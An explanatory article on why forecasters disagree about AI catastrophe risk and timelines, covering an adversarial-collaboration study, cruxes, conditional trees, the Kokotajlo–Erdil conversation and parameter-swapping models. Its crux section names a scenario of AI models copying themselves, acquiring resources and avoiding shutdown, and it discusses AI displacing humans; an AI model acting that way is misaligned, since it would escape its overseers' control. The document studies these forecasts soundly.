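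Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, because in a survey afterwards each side described the other's best arguments much as that side described them itself. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

Small changes in belief are common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said the answer was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas the institute's participants mostly had to rely on one another's arguments, which are weaker grounds for changing one's mind.

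### What the best crux was worth

The best crux due by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with the pair of opponents for whom it had the median effect, under the aliases Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned):

| | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe if "yes" | Catastrophe if "no" | Catastrophe overall |
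|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.20% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |

Their forecasts are 22.7 points apart. A "yes" on the best crux would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Weighted by the combined 22% chance of "yes", the average gap is 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues get 21.48 because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which puts the reduction at 1.2 points. By either method, the best crux closes only about a twentieth of the gap on average.

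Even that depends on whose probability of a "yes" one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael's forecast already allows for a "no". With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9 points. So Yael should expect no convergence, and the gain comes entirely from giving weight to Blake's view that a "yes" is unlikely.

Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the answer, and it was expected to widen the disagreement between the median pair of opponents by about 10%.

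Questions about AI's abilities explained surprisingly little of the disagreement. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, compared with the median concerned participant's 10%, and again would not have changed their estimate of the risk after learning the answer. Mathematical results like those of 2026 would therefore probably not have brought the two groups together.

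### Agreement about 2100, four centuries apart afterwards

Both groups thought "powerful AI", defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work, would probably arrive by 2100. The median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

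Asking only about capability by 2100 would have revealed no disagreement, though the two groups may still have disagreed about when this century powerful AI would come, since a 90% chance by 2100 is compatible with a median of 2035 or 2080. Most of the 405 years must come from what the sceptics expected to happen after powerful AI exists. Some expected a long tail of important tasks that still need people, as happened with driverless cars. Some thought physical skills would come much later than cognitive ones, and that AI would need physical skills to gain control over resources. In follow-up interviews, two said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data much as people do.

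The sceptics also thought it more likely that by 2100 powerful AI would exist without being widely deployed, because of its cost, a collective decision or some other reason. Their median probability was 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

A similar pattern appeared when participants divided up the next thousand years. They gave the chance that AI would first cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in wellbeing, in each period:

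| | Before 2100 | 2100–2200 | 2200–3023 | Not by 3023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 35% | 3% | 1% | 60% |
| Sceptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 70% |

The rows don't add up to exactly 100% because they are medians. The totals are fairly close, at 40% and 30%, and the groups mainly disagree about timing. The apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous is therefore partly about timelines.

One question, whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, was close to a direct question about transformative AI. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. The lowest forecast in the concerned group was 15%, above the sceptics' highest of 11.2%. Although the question was central to the disagreement about timelines, learning the answer would have pushed the groups further apart about catastrophe. Ten participants thought such growth would mean more risk,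 eight thought it would mean less because it would show that people had powerful AI under control, and four saw no difference.

All of this comes from 11 people a side in the spring of 2023, and many of them called their long-range answers speculative.

### Whether explicit models would have helped

Critics of the project object that participants argued mostly in prose and made little use of explicit models, such as the one Tom Davidson built to estimate how quickly AI could automate research. With a model, opponents can point to the number they reject, which the critics think would have brought the groups closer together.

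That seems more likely for dates than for catastrophe, because models of timelines have measurable inputs such as spending on chips. One sceptic did try a model of catastrophe, working through a series of questions by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that breaks the risk from AI into steps. The result was about a hundredth of the sceptic's existing forecast, so adopting it would have widened the disagreement. Sceptics also tended to distrust long chains of reasoning about the future, and may have seen a model as another such chain.

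A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the kinds of argument the two groups prefer may follow from their positions. Someone who expects a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while someone who expects continuity can point to the historical record. If so, the sceptics might rely on theory just as much in a debate where the record was against them.

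Asking people what they would think if something happened also relies on them knowing the answer. Concerned participants spent ten minutes forecasting the risk on the assumption that AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, and their median was 37%. When they spent about an hour on essentially the same question, their median fell to 17%, below the 25% they had started with. After more thought, they seemed to find the incidents mildly reassuring instead of alarming, perhaps because some expected the world to react.

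### Conditional trees

The study scored each question separately and did not ask participants how they would respond to a combination of answers, although several will arrive together. The institute's related project on conditional trees uses AI experts' forecasts to arrange questions in a branching order that is as informative as possible about AI risk. Each answer leads to a different next question, the one that matters most in that case.

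The method would also work for arrival dates. Here is an invented tree for transformative AI by 2050. The first question is whether AI can run research projects without human help by 2030, which the forecaster gives a 40% chance. If it can, the next question is whether by 2032 AI can learn an unfamiliar office job in a month (50%). If it can't, the next question is whether spending on training compute is still growing fast in 2032 (30%).

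| Research without help by 2030? | Next question | Chance of this branch | Transformative AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Learns a new job in a month: yes | 20% | 95% |
| Yes | Learns a new job in a month: no | 20% | 55% |
| No | Compute spending still growing fast: yes | 18% | 45% |
| No | Compute spending still growing fast: no | 42% | 20% |

Weighting each forecast by the chance of its branch gives 46.5% overall. Another forecaster might reach nearly the same total from quite different branches, and only the trees would show the disagreement. The tree also shows that once AI can do research alone, the forecast depends heavily on how fast it learns other jobs, so that is the question to watch next.

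A full tree ten questions deep has 1,024 final branches, each needing its own forecast, so its designers have to drop most of them. The questions on later branches also concern increasingly unfamiliar scenarios, where the answers are probably even less stable than those about the two incidents.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil

For some pairs of forecasters, most of the difference in dates comes from disagreement on one question. In November 2026 Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The two agreed on more than Patel had expected.

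Erdil traced their main disagreement to the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps speeding up AI research for a long time on a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks the current evidence is too weak to make such a singularity likely. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. He expects the resulting faster progress to remove AI's current weaknesses fairly quickly, including its need for far more data than people need.

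Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil puts it at 20%. Both thought this was not a huge difference, although their forecast dates are 13 years apart.

A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose an explosion brings full automation at once, and that without one there is no full automation before 2029. Let x be the chance of full automation by 2040 if there is no explosion. Erdil's median then requires:

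0.20 + 0.80 × x = 0.50, so x = 37.5%

Now raise the chance of an explosion from 20% to 50% and change nothing else. Half of the probability falls before 2029, so the median moves from 2040 to 2029. The table also gives the values in between, assuming that without an explosion the chance of full automation is the same in every year from 2029, about 4%:

| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Median for full automation |
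|---|---|
| 0% | 2045 |
| 10% | 2043 |
| 20% (Erdil) | 2040 |
| 30% | 2037 |
| 40% | 2033 |
| 50% | 2029 |

The rest of the forecast changes much less than the median. Going from 20% to 50% raises the chance of full automation by 2040 from 50% to 69%, and lowers the chance that it comes after 2060 from 21% to 13%. A modest difference in one probability can therefore produce medians that are far apart, and comparing only the medians makes the two men seem to disagree more than they do.

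The assumption that an explosion brings full automation at once favours early dates. AI could outperform every expert before the robots, factories and permission needed for full automation were in place. If getting them took five years, the median in the last row would be about 2033 or 2034 instead of 2029. Kokotajlo's dates also refer to superintelligence rather than full automation, and his views about a world without an explosion may differ from Erdil's. The calculation shows that the one disagreement would be enough to explain the gap, but not that it is the only one.

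Words like "likely" can make a small difference look large in the same way. The AI Futures Project says a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees but puts the chance not far below 50%. If the project means 55% and Mowshowitz means 45%, they hold almost the same view. Mowshowitz also points out that people discussing timelines may be predicting dates for different events, so it helps to check this before looking for a crux.

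### What "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" have in common

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, seem to disagree with Kokotajlo much more than Erdil does. Yet in 2025 they and several *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement of what they agreed on. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, if it ever does, and that strong AGI arriving soon would not be normal. They also agreed that AI would probably soon master most existing benchmarks but might still fail at everyday tasks. Both groups accepted that strong AGI might not arrive this decade and that AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

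In the formula's terms, the two sides partly agreed about what the world looks like with and without C, but the chance of C remained in dispute. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) similarly defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through AI that improves itself.

But Narayanan also argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kokotajlo would reject that claim, which is about what happens if AI starts to improve itself. So the calculation that worked for Erdil wouldn't work for Narayanan. Raising his chance of self-improving AI to 50% might bring his date for a superhuman researcher forward by years but barely move his date for the end of ordinary jobs. Joint statements are good at showing where two sides use the same words, but people who sign the same sentence about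 strong AGI may still expect different things to happen in the year after it arrives.

### Models with adjustable parameters

Two people can use a shared model to extend the calculation about Erdil from one assumption to many. They each enter their own numbers, then swap them one at a time to see which swap changes the forecast date most.

The AI Futures Project's simple calculation for an automated coder is small enough to show this. Kokotajlo's settings were a current speed-up of 2, a gain that doubles every five months and a target speed-up of 20. Imagine a more cautious user who disagrees with all three:

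| Change to Kokotajlo's settings | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Target speed-up of 50 instead of 20 | December 2028 |
| Current speed-up of 1.3 instead of 2 | February 2029 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months instead of 5 | February 2030 |
| All three | September 2032 |

The doubling time matters most, so these two people should focus on it rather than on how fast engineers work today. Its share of the 52-month gap depends on the order in which they change the assumptions. It adds 21 months if they change it first and 37 if they change it last, because a longer doubling time adds more delay when more doublings remain.

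This only works if both people accept the model's structure. Suppose the cautious user thinks the speed-up will level off at 10, because engineers will always have to decide what to build. The user can't express that view as a doubling time. They could enter a very long one, but the model would then produce a date for a larger speed-up, which they think will never happen. Larger models can have the same problem. Epoch AI's GATE, for example, has no setting for slow regulators.

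Such a user can still put a probability on the model being roughly right. Say a model gives full automation by 2040 a 90% chance, and two people accept every number in it. Both would put the chance at 10% if the model is wrong. One thinks the model is 70% likely to be roughly right and the other thinks 20%, so their forecasts are 66% and 26%. They could not find the source of this 40-point gap by swapping parameters.
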